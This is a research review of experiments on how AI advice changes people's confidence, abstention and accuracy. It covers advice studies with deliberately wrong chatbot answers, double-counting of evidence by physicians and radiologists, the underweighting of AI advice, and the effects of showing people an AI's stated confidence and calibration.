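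The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. In Study 1a, the first experiment, it answered live, and about a tenth of requests failed. From Study 1b onwards, participants saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved for each question. The model's low accuracy is weak evidence about current AI in general, since stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got most of the same questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them.

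In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Study | Money at stake | Abstained, without AI → with AI | Right, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
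| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The percentages of right answers are shares of all questions, including those people abstained on. So the AI must have led some people to answer wrongly who would otherwise have been right, not just people who would have abstained.

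The 7% in Study 4 is close to what people would have scored by copying every answer. One of the three saved answers about the turtle was "green", which the researchers accepted as correct, so they would have been right at least once in every 18 questions, or 6% of the time.

Money made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2, they asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right. Money did much less to restore abstention. None of the three studies supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on abstention.

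Choosing to answer cost people money. Because a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, a person with no other reason to answer should do so only if they are more than 50% sure. In Study 4, people with money at stake lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI, but less than 1 cent without it.

### What the confidence figures include

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Study 2. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Overconfidence, calculated as confidence minus accuracy, was about 2 points without AI and 66 with it. When money was at stake, confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, and overconfidence was about 4 points without AI and 56 with it.

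These averages include people who answered "I don't know". They were still asked "How confident are you about your answer?", and it isn't obvious what their ratings mean. Someone might choose 0 because they have no answer, or 100 because they are certain that they don't know.

This ambiguity could matter because people abstained on 17% of questions without AI and on only 1% with it. If every abstainer chose 0, the people who answered without AI had an average confidence of about 36. If every abstainer chose 100, that average was about 15. With AI, it was between 76 and 77 in either case. Confidence among people who gave an answer therefore rose by at least 40 points, so how abstentions were recorded cannot explain most of the increase.

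The researchers suspect, however, that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. Without AI, people abstained less often in Study 2 than in any of the other studies.

### Could a reasonable person have made the same mistake?

Suppose people have learned from experience that chatbots are right about 80% of the time. In an experiment, they use a chatbot to answer questions they know nothing about, so they copy its answers and report 80% confidence. If the experimenter has made the chatbot right only 50% of the time, their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 points, even though they weighed the advice sensibly given what they knew. For anyone who copies the AI and reports how often they expect it to be right, this gap equals the AI's expected accuracy minus its actual accuracy.

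By this reasoning, even a 66-point gap need not show poor judgment. Someone who expected the AI to be right three-quarters of the time and copied its answers would report about 75% confidence, which is what participants reported. It would also be reasonable to stop abstaining, because with an expected accuracy of 80%, each answer should earn an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cents, while abstaining earns nothing.

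Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know this, and whether it was sensible to follow the advice depends on what they had reason to believe. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested people's willingness to abstain when AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best choice. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it."

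The 80% is only an illustration, and neither research team reports what percentage of answers participants expected to be right. A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found mixed but slightly positive views of chatbot reliability, which can't be converted into a percentage.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment lets us estimate how much the rigged error rate matters. The table varies only how often the chatbot is right. It uses participants' measured accuracy with right advice (71.0%) and wrong advice (31.5%), and assumes their confidence stays at 77.0.

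| | Participants' accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 65.3 | 19.5 points |
| Chatbot right 50% of the time, as in the experiment | 51.3% | 77.0 | 25.7 points |
| Chatbot right 70% of the time | 59.2% | 77.0 | 17.8 points |
| Chatbot right 90% of the time | 67.1% | 77.0 | 9.9 points |

If the chatbot had been right more than about two-thirds of the time, access to it would have made people less overconfident on average. People might have been more confident with a better chatbot, but the experiment suggests an increase of only about 3 points if it were right 90% of the time, too little to change the result. The rise in average overconfidence therefore depends on Shaw and Nave's choice to make half of the chatbot's answers wrong.

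Not every such finding is an artefact of deliberately wrong advice. Advice still widened the gap in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the models made their own mistakes and were right 70% of the time. If people there expected more than 70%, they overestimated real models that nobody had rigged.

Mistakenly expecting the AI to be right also can't fully explain the results of the rigged experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had the same reasons to trust the AI whether or not money was at stake, but those with money at stake got more answers right. They must have used relevant knowledge, either their own or found elsewhere, that the others didn't use. Similarly, people can check a bat-and-ball answer with simple arithmetic, even if they expect the chatbot to be right. Skipping that check may be a reasonable way to save effort when nothing depends on the answer, but a reviewer's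 job is to check.

### Catching the wrong answers

If an AI is right 90% of the time, an insurance assessor who approves every recommendation with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average but still approves all ten wrong recommendations in every hundred. Oversight matters when the AI is wrong, however rarely that happens, so an experimenter who creates many such cases is studying the right ones.

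People who consulted the chatbot on Shaw and Nave's puzzles rejected 20% of its wrong answers in the first experiment and 27% in the pooled data. Unlike the overconfidence gap, this kind of catch rate doesn't automatically rise or fall with the share of wrong answers, though it may change if people adjust to how reliable the AI seems.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this kind of adjustment. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the model always argued against their original answer.

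When the model argued for a false answer on the fifth question, 96% of students accepted it if the model had been right on all four earlier questions, compared with 71% if it had been right on only two. The groups were small (24 and 21 students), but the results suggest that a good record makes a later error harder to catch. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors from an AI that is rarely wrong than participants caught in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

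Across all groups, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat 0% confidence as a pure guess between the two options, so students went from thinking they had about a 60% chance of being right to about 88%. The model was right for only about half the students, so the expectation argument applies here too.

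The model still persuaded students 61% of the time after giving four wrong answers in a row. Four answers may be too few to outweigh long experience, so this is not necessarily a failure to learn. For example, someone who saw a chatbot get 8 out of 10 questions right and then 4 wrong would have seen it get 8 out of 14 right, or 57%, which is still better than a guess.

In experiments without feedback, students did not learn to tell a model that was always wrong from one that was always right. The wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the right one 38%. Reviewers can lack feedback too. For example, an assessor who never finds out which approved claims were fraudulent has no record to learn from.

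### What less abstention could mean for escalation

A reviewer who is unsure can escalate the case to someone else, much as Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could say "I don't know". Study 4 is the closest match because its participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it, as reviewers usually do. With money at stake, they answered 14% of the questions correctly, abstained on 7% and answered 79% incorrectly. If reviewers behaved the same way, most of the AI's errors would lead to wrong decisions, and few would reach a colleague who might catch them.

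But saying "I don't know" to a film question gets nobody closer to the answer, whereas escalating a claim passes it to someone with more time or knowledge. An insurer can require escalation in certain cases, or discourage it, for instance by judging assessors on how many claims they close. An assessor also has a file to read, while film details are hard to check just by thinking about them.

Less abstention can be a good thing. If an AI is usually right, an assessor saves time by no longer escalating cases that the AI has handled correctly. The harm comes from failing to escalate the cases that the AI got wrong. Almost all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether people would abstain more on an AI's errors than on its correct answers.

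It is also unclear why people stopped abstaining. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they respond. But people may have kept the same standard and felt surer, which would also reduce escalation in an office with a fixed 75% threshold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often people abstain with and without AI when they are equally confident.

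## Why agreement with an AI can raise confidence too far

When an insurance assessor and an AI system separately conclude that a claim is valid, the assessor has good reason to feel surer, because an answer that two reviewers reach separately is more likely to be right than one that only one of them reached. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the assessor followed the AI, or if both relied on the same forged invoice. An assessor who overlooks this will become too confident.

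This may be why AI advice sometimes raises confidence more than accuracy. Experiments show that doctors make this mistake, but also that people often give AI advice too little weight, which should limit their confidence.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the assessor, working alone, is right on 66% of claims, as Sun and colleagues' participants were on their questions without AI, and the AI is right on 75%. Each claim has two possible answers, pay or reject. If the assessor and the AI work separately and make unrelated mistakes, they are both right on 0.66 × 0.75 = 49.5% of claims and both wrong on 0.34 × 0.25 = 8.5%. With only two possible answers, they also agree when they are both wrong, so they agree on 58% of claims in total. Their shared answer is right in 49.5 / 58 = 85% of those cases. If h is the human's accuracy and a is the AI's, the calculation is:

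chance of being right after independent agreement = ha / [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

Now suppose the assessor is busy and adopts the AI's answer on 80% of claims without forming a view. Out of 1,000 claims, that makes 800 automatic agreements, of which 600 are right. The assessor judges the other 200 independently and agrees with the AI on 116 of them, and 99 of those shared answers are right. Altogether, they agree on 916 claims and are right on 699 of them, or 76%. An assessor who still believes that agreement is right 85% of the time is overconfident by 9 points. If c is the share of claims on which the assessor copies the AI, the general formula is:

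chance of being right after agreement = [ca + (1 − c)ha] / [c + (1 − c)(ha + (1 − h)(1 − a))]

| Share of answers copied (c) | How often they agree | Right when they agree | Gap if the assessor believes 85.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 0 points |
| 20% | 66.4% | 82.2% | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 6.5 points |
| 80% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 9.0 points |
| 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 10.3 points |

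As the assessor copies more, the AI agrees with the assessor more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Treating copied answers as independent agreement can add at most about 10 points of overconfidence in this example, because an assessor who copies everything is still right as often as the AI. The limit is lower with a better AI. If the AI were right on 95% of claims, independent agreement would be right 97% of the time, so this mistake could add only about 2 points.

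People who answer before they see the advice can avoid the mistake by remembering whether they changed their minds. In the example, an assessor who judges every claim independently disagrees with the AI on 42% of them, and the AI is right on 61% of those. Switching to the AI's answer makes sense in those cases, but with 61% confidence rather than 85%. An assessor who distinguishes between switching and agreeing from the start will be 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time. An assessor who sees the recommendation first can't make this distinction, because they have no earlier answer to remember.

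Even an assessor who copies nothing may be using the same evidence as the AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe this with a mathematical model. They divide evidence into separate clues and define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose a claim is as likely to be valid as not before anyone looks at it, and the assessor's clues make it 75% likely to be valid, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI's clues, taken alone, also give odds of 3 to 1. If all the clues are different, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. If some overlap, and the assessor and the AI generally have equally good evidence, the model gives:

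combined odds = 9^(1 / (1 + λ))

When the assessor already has half of the AI's clues, the combined odds are about 4.3 to 1, or 81%. When the assessor already has all of them, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%, because the AI has added no new evidence. An assessor who ignores the overlap will be 90% sure in every case.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the mistake of treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Enke and Zimmermann documented it in a 2019 study of how people form beliefs. The mistake does no harm when the human and the AI rely on separate evidence, so its importance depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

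### Doctors who count the same evidence twice

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) ran the most direct test with AI advice in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. In one part of the study, the physicians saw two results that always agreed, one from a hypothetical AI tool and one from a dipstick, a quick urine test. The researchers told some physicians that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result and others that it had not.

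If the AI has already made good use of the dipstick result, seeing that result separately gives physicians no new information. Yet physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both groups. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after two positive results than after a positive AI result alone, even when the second result was redundant.

According to the accuracy figures that some of the physicians received, a positive AI result doubles the odds of infection, so a physician who starts at 50% should move to 67%. A positive dipstick result multiplies the odds by 1.4. A physician who counts the dipstick again after seeing the AI result will reach 74%, 7 points too high.

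Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the same mistake among radiologists, though they had to infer it from the radiologists' answers. 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of abnormalities, with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

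The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why the radiologists did worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, may miss some of the benefit but will not make a worse decision than before. Something must have moved the radiologists in the wrong direction, and correlation neglect can do that.

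Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. The AI's prediction already reflects the shadow. If the AI usually gives 60% for shadows like this one, the radiologist has reason to lower their estimate, even though 30% taken alone would be a reason to raise it because it is twice the usual rate.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated which way each AI prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate, first by treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading and then by allowing for the overlap between the two. The two methods gave opposite directions in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases seeing the prediction moved radiologists' estimates an average of 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. A statistical model in which radiologists treated the prediction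 as independent also fit the data much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap.

The researchers did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, and it relies on assumptions about what radiologists saw in the X-rays. The Danish study avoids those assumptions because Huang and colleagues told physicians exactly what the AI had used. Both studies provide evidence of double-counting, but neither reports how much it changed the overconfidence gap.

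### Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

People might also become too confident because they mistake available information for their own knowledge. Someone who reads a clear explanation from a chatbot may find it so obvious that they believe they already knew it or could have worked it out. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies of online search that describe a similar illusion.

The two explanations predict different levels of confidence once the AI is no longer available. If people only overvalue agreement, they should be too sure of the answers the AI supported but no surer than usual when they answer a new question alone. If they mistake the AI's knowledge for their own, their extra confidence should carry over to the new question.

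The evidence so far gives little support to a lasting illusion. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study who received advice on two events were no more confident when they then planned a final one alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had practised with AI underestimated their scores on a later test. However, participants in both studies judged their performance on a whole task. People might still believe they already knew a particular fact the AI had just told them.

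That belief could also lead to double-counting. Suppose an assessor reads the AI's reasons for paying a claim and thinks, "That's what I thought too." The assessor now seems to have two opinions in favor of paying, their own and the AI's, although both came from the AI. Researchers could separate this from ordinary double-counting by recording people's answers before the advice and later asking them to recall those answers.

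### People also give AI advice too little weight

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated the AI's predictions as new evidence but gave them too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight of 0.88, where 1 is correct for each. The researchers call underweighting the AI's evidence "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

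The Danish physicians also discounted AI. In the main part of the study, Huang and colleagues randomly labelled a test result as coming from either an AI tool or a dipstick, with the same stated accuracy. Dipstick results changed physicians' estimates of the probability of infection by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and AI results changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Among physicians who received AI results, 34% barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who received dipstick results. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to mention general scepticism about it or a lack of transparency.

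This reluctance led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. According to the accuracy figures they had received, a negative AI result was stronger evidence than a positive one. If the probability of infection was 50% beforehand, a positive result should have raised it to 67%, and a negative result should have lowered it to 25%. The physicians reacted about correctly to positive results but too little to negative ones.

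Experts in other fields discount advice too. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 people recruited online to make forecasts, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Participants then saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and could revise their forecasts. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm.

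People may discount advice because they distrust the adviser or because they trust themselves too much. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, which suggests that too much faith in their own judgment explained the gap.

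*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured the two causes separately. In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could also search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed GPT-4o (73.3%).

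Although the averages were similar, the results differed widely depending on GPT-4o's probability. When that probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying GPT-4o. Participants were also overconfident. 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

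In a second experiment, participants judged some statements with GPT-4o's probability and others without it. The researchers used the judgments made without it to estimate how good people's own information was and how much weight it deserved. They calculated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance either.

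The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Overall, this barely reduced the quality of their own information. The reduction was clearest for statements that GPT-4o rated below 25%, where the chance that their own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. Less effort also makes agreement less valuable, because a person who has hardly checked a statement has little independent evidence to add.

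The fact-checkers mainly trusted themselves too much, while the radiologists mainly trusted the AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Logg and colleagues' security professionals did distrust advice, but nobody measured how well they knew their own abilities. The tasks also differed, since the radiologists and their AI read the same X-ray, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The fact-checkers' judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's, so treating the two as independent was nearly correct.

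### How underweighting and overconfidence can coexist

People can move too little toward advice and still become more confident in their answers. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and stated the probability that they were within 10 pounds. They then saw advice that was only 1 pound off. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, they moved 45% of the way toward it, and their confidence rose from 71% to 80%. When it was labeled as coming from other people, they moved 30% of the way, and their confidence rose from 71% to 75%.

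This result shows that an algorithm's advice can raise both reliance and confidence more than the same advice from people. In the perceptual study that Dolan describes, by contrast, people felt less sure with a machine partner. Because the advice here was nearly perfect, accuracy rose as well, so the result doesn't show that people became overconfident.

The weights estimated for the radiologists and fact-checkers show how the two errors combine. Suppose again that a person's own evidence gives a 75% chance that an answer is right, and that the AI has separate evidence of equal strength. Each piece of evidence alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and its weight is the exponent applied to those odds. The person then puts the odds that the answer is right at 3^(own weight + AI weight) when the AI agrees, and at 3^(own weight − AI weight) when it disagrees.

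| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on AI evidence | Confidence if the AI agrees | Confidence in own answer if the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 93% | 71% |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | 78% | 66% |

A person who weighs the evidence as the fact-checkers did is slightly too sure when the AI agrees and far too sure when it disagrees. They put too much faith in their own evidence, which leads them to underweight the AI and be overconfident. A person who weighs the evidence as the radiologists did is overconfident when the AI disagrees, but less sure than is justified when it agrees.

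However, too much faith in oneself doesn't explain why AI advice would increase overconfidence. If the fact-checker gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6, they would be 85% sure before seeing the AI's answer, with a 75% chance of being right. After seeing it, they would be 93% sure when the AI agreed and 71% sure when it disagreed, for an average of about 85%. They would also keep their own answer every time, so their accuracy would stay at 75%. Their confidence would exceed their accuracy by about 10 points both before and after seeing the AI's answer.

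Double-counting could widen the gap, but underweighting the AI's evidence can cancel this out. Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. The data could not show clearly how much people allowed for overlap.

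In the 75% example, someone with that weight who ignores the overlap completely will be 80% sure after agreement. If they already have half of the AI's clues, the correct figure is 81%. Persuading this person to trust the AI fully, without teaching them about the overlap, would raise their confidence to 90%. Training that corrects underweighting could therefore make reviewers overconfident. Kong and colleagues make the related point that accuracy can be higher when people who ignore overlap also trust the AI slightly less than they should.

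Double-counting also does not easily explain why unsure people accounted for most of the growing gap in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because someone who is guessing has no judgment of their own to count alongside the AI's. The unsure people may have expected the AI to be more reliable than it was, or mistaken its answer for something they had half known.

Agreement better explains overconfidence in people who already lean toward an answer, as many reviewers do. An assessor usually reads the same file as the AI, so their judgments are likely to overlap. Whether the assessor becomes overconfident then depends on how much weight they give the AI's judgment, and the experts in these studies mostly gave it too little.

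## How the AI's stated confidence affects the human's

Many AI systems can state their confidence in each answer, which could help reviewers decide how much weight to give it. An assessor who sees "55%" beside a recommendation, for example, has a reason to read the file again. Experiments on showing people the AI's confidence have had mixed results. It made people less sure of their mistakes when the AI was an image classifier, but widened the overconfidence gap with the chatbots in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

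### An image classifier with four levels of certainty

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment from August 2019 in which 458 people sorted 100 photographs into ten classes, some as similar as two breeds of dog. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and rated their certainty from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("certain"). About a third worked alone. Another third saw the class suggested by an image classifier that was right on 77% of the photographs. The rest also saw the classifier's certainty, on the same four-step scale.

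Average certainty was 3.34 without advice, 3.55 with advice, and 3.42 with advice plus the classifier's certainty. Advice also made people more accurate, so greater certainty might have been justified. To check, Taudien and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones in a statistical model, which gives these averages:

| Average certainty (1 to 4) | No advice | Advice | Advice plus AI's certainty |
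|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2.96 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Right answers | 3.52 | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Seeing the classifier's advice without its certainty raised people's certainty most on the photographs they got wrong, so their certainty became a poorer guide to their mistakes. People who saw both the advice and the classifier's certainty were slightly less sure of their wrong answers than people who worked without the classifier, and their certainty distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than that of either other group.

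Taudien and colleagues describe this as a reduction in overconfidence. Strictly, confidence ratings given in words can show only better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The groups also made different mistakes. People with advice probably made more of the same errors as the classifier, and people naturally feel surer of an error when an adviser agrees with it. The pattern weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each photograph was.

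Showing people the classifier's certainty also had a drawback. Taudien and colleagues note that, in earlier work on the same task, people who saw it accepted the classifier's suggestions less often, even when the suggestions were right.

### Why the chatbots' figures had the opposite effect

The format may help explain why the figures in Sun and colleagues' experiment made people more overconfident. The chatbots gave percentages, while the image classifier's certainty appeared in words participants were already using for their own answers.

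Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same display can help with one AI and hurt with another. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in distorted images with help from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw the classifier's confidence in each option as a shade of green. With the best classifier, the shading raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, and people switched their answers more often than without it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused the harm, since the worst classifier's confidence was also the least accurate, but they could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of the classifier's lower accuracy.

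The range of confidence levels an AI states may also matter. When Sun and colleagues tested their models on 10,000 questions, average stated confidence was 94% for GPT-4o, 95% for o1 and 86% for the small Llama model. Participants were about 68% sure before seeing any advice, so almost every figure they were shown was higher than their own. Taudien and colleagues' classifier could also show lower confidence labels, and these had the largest effect. Compared with advice alone, the label "uncertain" reduced people's certainty by about 0.4 on wrong answers and 0.5 on right ones, while "certain" raised it by 0.1 on right answers.

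The chatbots' stated confidence was also badly calibrated. The three models answered only 63% to 73% of the 10,000 questions correctly, and their confidence was 22 to 30 points too high. In the advice experiment, answers marked "85%" were right about half the time, while those marked above 90% were right more than three-quarters of the time.

People who saw these figures responded to them, but not nearly enough. Their confidence rose by about 17 points when the figure was above 90% and by 13 when it was lower. That is a difference of 3 or 4 points, while the accuracy of the two kinds of answer differed by more than 25 points.

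The AI's confidence figures might have helped if participants had instead seen how often the AI was right at each stated level, roughly "78%" instead of "95%" and "51%" instead of "85%". Sun and colleagues did not test this. In their data, the stated figures were both poorly calibrated and confined to a narrow range, since an overconfident model rarely gives a low figure.

### Labels that point the wrong way

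*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an AI's confidence labels matched the correctness of its suggestions. The study gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. After answering alone, participants saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the suggestion, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was reversed, and the other five carried the medium label.

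Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 when it did not. So a confidence display needs more than a wide range of simple labels to be useful.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "well calibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of its 80% answers, and this experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The experiment varied something closer to discrimination. Every participant also saw both kinds of label mixed together, so the 20-point and 2-point results do not come from people working with two different systems. Participants who paid any attention to the labels would do better where the labels were right.

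Fregosi and colleagues found that participants were less likely to follow the AI when it expressed low confidence, which protected them from wrong advice but also led them to reject correct advice. When participants started with a right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, the odds ratio for switching versus keeping their answer was 0.46 if the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 if it expressed low confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, the odds ratio for staying wrong versus accepting the correction was 0.53 with high confidence and almost 6 with low confidence.

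Participants rated confident suggestions more useful than low-confidence ones, at an average of 2.48 out of 4 against 1.87. Whether the confidence label was accurate made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make an AI sound sure than to make its stated confidence accurate.

The puzzles came in a fixed order and differed between conditions, so some of the effect may come from the puzzles themselves. People again rated their own confidence on a four-point scale, so it is unknown whether the overconfidence gap grew.

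### People's confidence moves toward the AI's

Even an accurate confidence figure can mislead people if they apply it to their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, stating their confidence each time as a percentage from 51 to 100. The AI was close to well calibrated, with average confidence of 80.4% and accuracy of 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

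People's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to 80% while they worked with the AI. After the AI was gone, the effect weakened, but their confidence was still closer to 80% than it had been at the start. Participants stated this confidence before they saw the AI's answer to each question, so counting the same evidence twice can't explain the change. Li and colleagues think people imitate the confidence they see, as members of human groups do. The people who planned events with GPT-4's advice showed no such lasting change, but they had not seen a series of confidence figures.

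Whether this movement helps depends on the person's accuracy, their confidence and the AI's confidence. Suppose three people are each right 64% of the time and the AI's average confidence is 80%.

| Person's confidence at first | Gap at first | Gap after moving halfway to 80% | Gap after moving all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 points | 21 points | 16 points |
| 70% | 6 points | 11 points | 16 points |
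| 56% | −8 points | 4 points | 16 points |

As people shift their confidence toward the AI's, the most overconfident person becomes less overconfident, while the mildly overconfident person becomes more so. The underconfident person becomes better calibrated at first, then overconfident. Anyone who fully adopts the AI's confidence ends up with a gap equal to that confidence minus their own accuracy, no matter how well the AI's confidence matches its own accuracy.

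Most participants resembled the second person. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, 25 were more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. Confidence also became less informative about who was good at the task. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation was close to zero in the later stages.

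Borrowing the AI's confidence is more reasonable for a joint decision. Some participants gave a final answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and their average confidence in those answers was within about 3 points of the AI's. Their final answers matched the AI's on 88% of questions, and the AI was right on 80%, so confidence near 80% was probably about right. They were mistaken to be just as confident in predictions they made alone.

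For other participants, the system automatically chose the human's or the AI's answer, whichever was given with more confidence. In this group, people with worse calibration made less accurate joint decisions with the AI, since an overconfident person can overrule a better-informed AI. A third group only watched the AI decide. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the three arrangements in how much people's confidence changed, which suggests that supervising an AI may be enough to move a person's confidence toward the AI's.

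Feedback weakened the effect. Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right, which gave those who kept making errors a reason to be less sure. Their confidence still moved toward the AI's while they worked with it, but less than without feedback. In the final stage, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly different from the gap at the start.

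The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice alone might explain why some people grew more confident. The AI's average confidence was always about 80%. Some people who began above that level became less confident, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation, but a second AI with an average confidence of 60% would have tested it better.

### How well calibrated current models are

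The effect of displaying a model's confidence therefore depends partly on the model, and those in Sun and colleagues' study are now outdated. The oldest, GPT-3.5, had 94% confidence but only 35% accuracy. Several newer models do much better on some tests.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds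 of question. But five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

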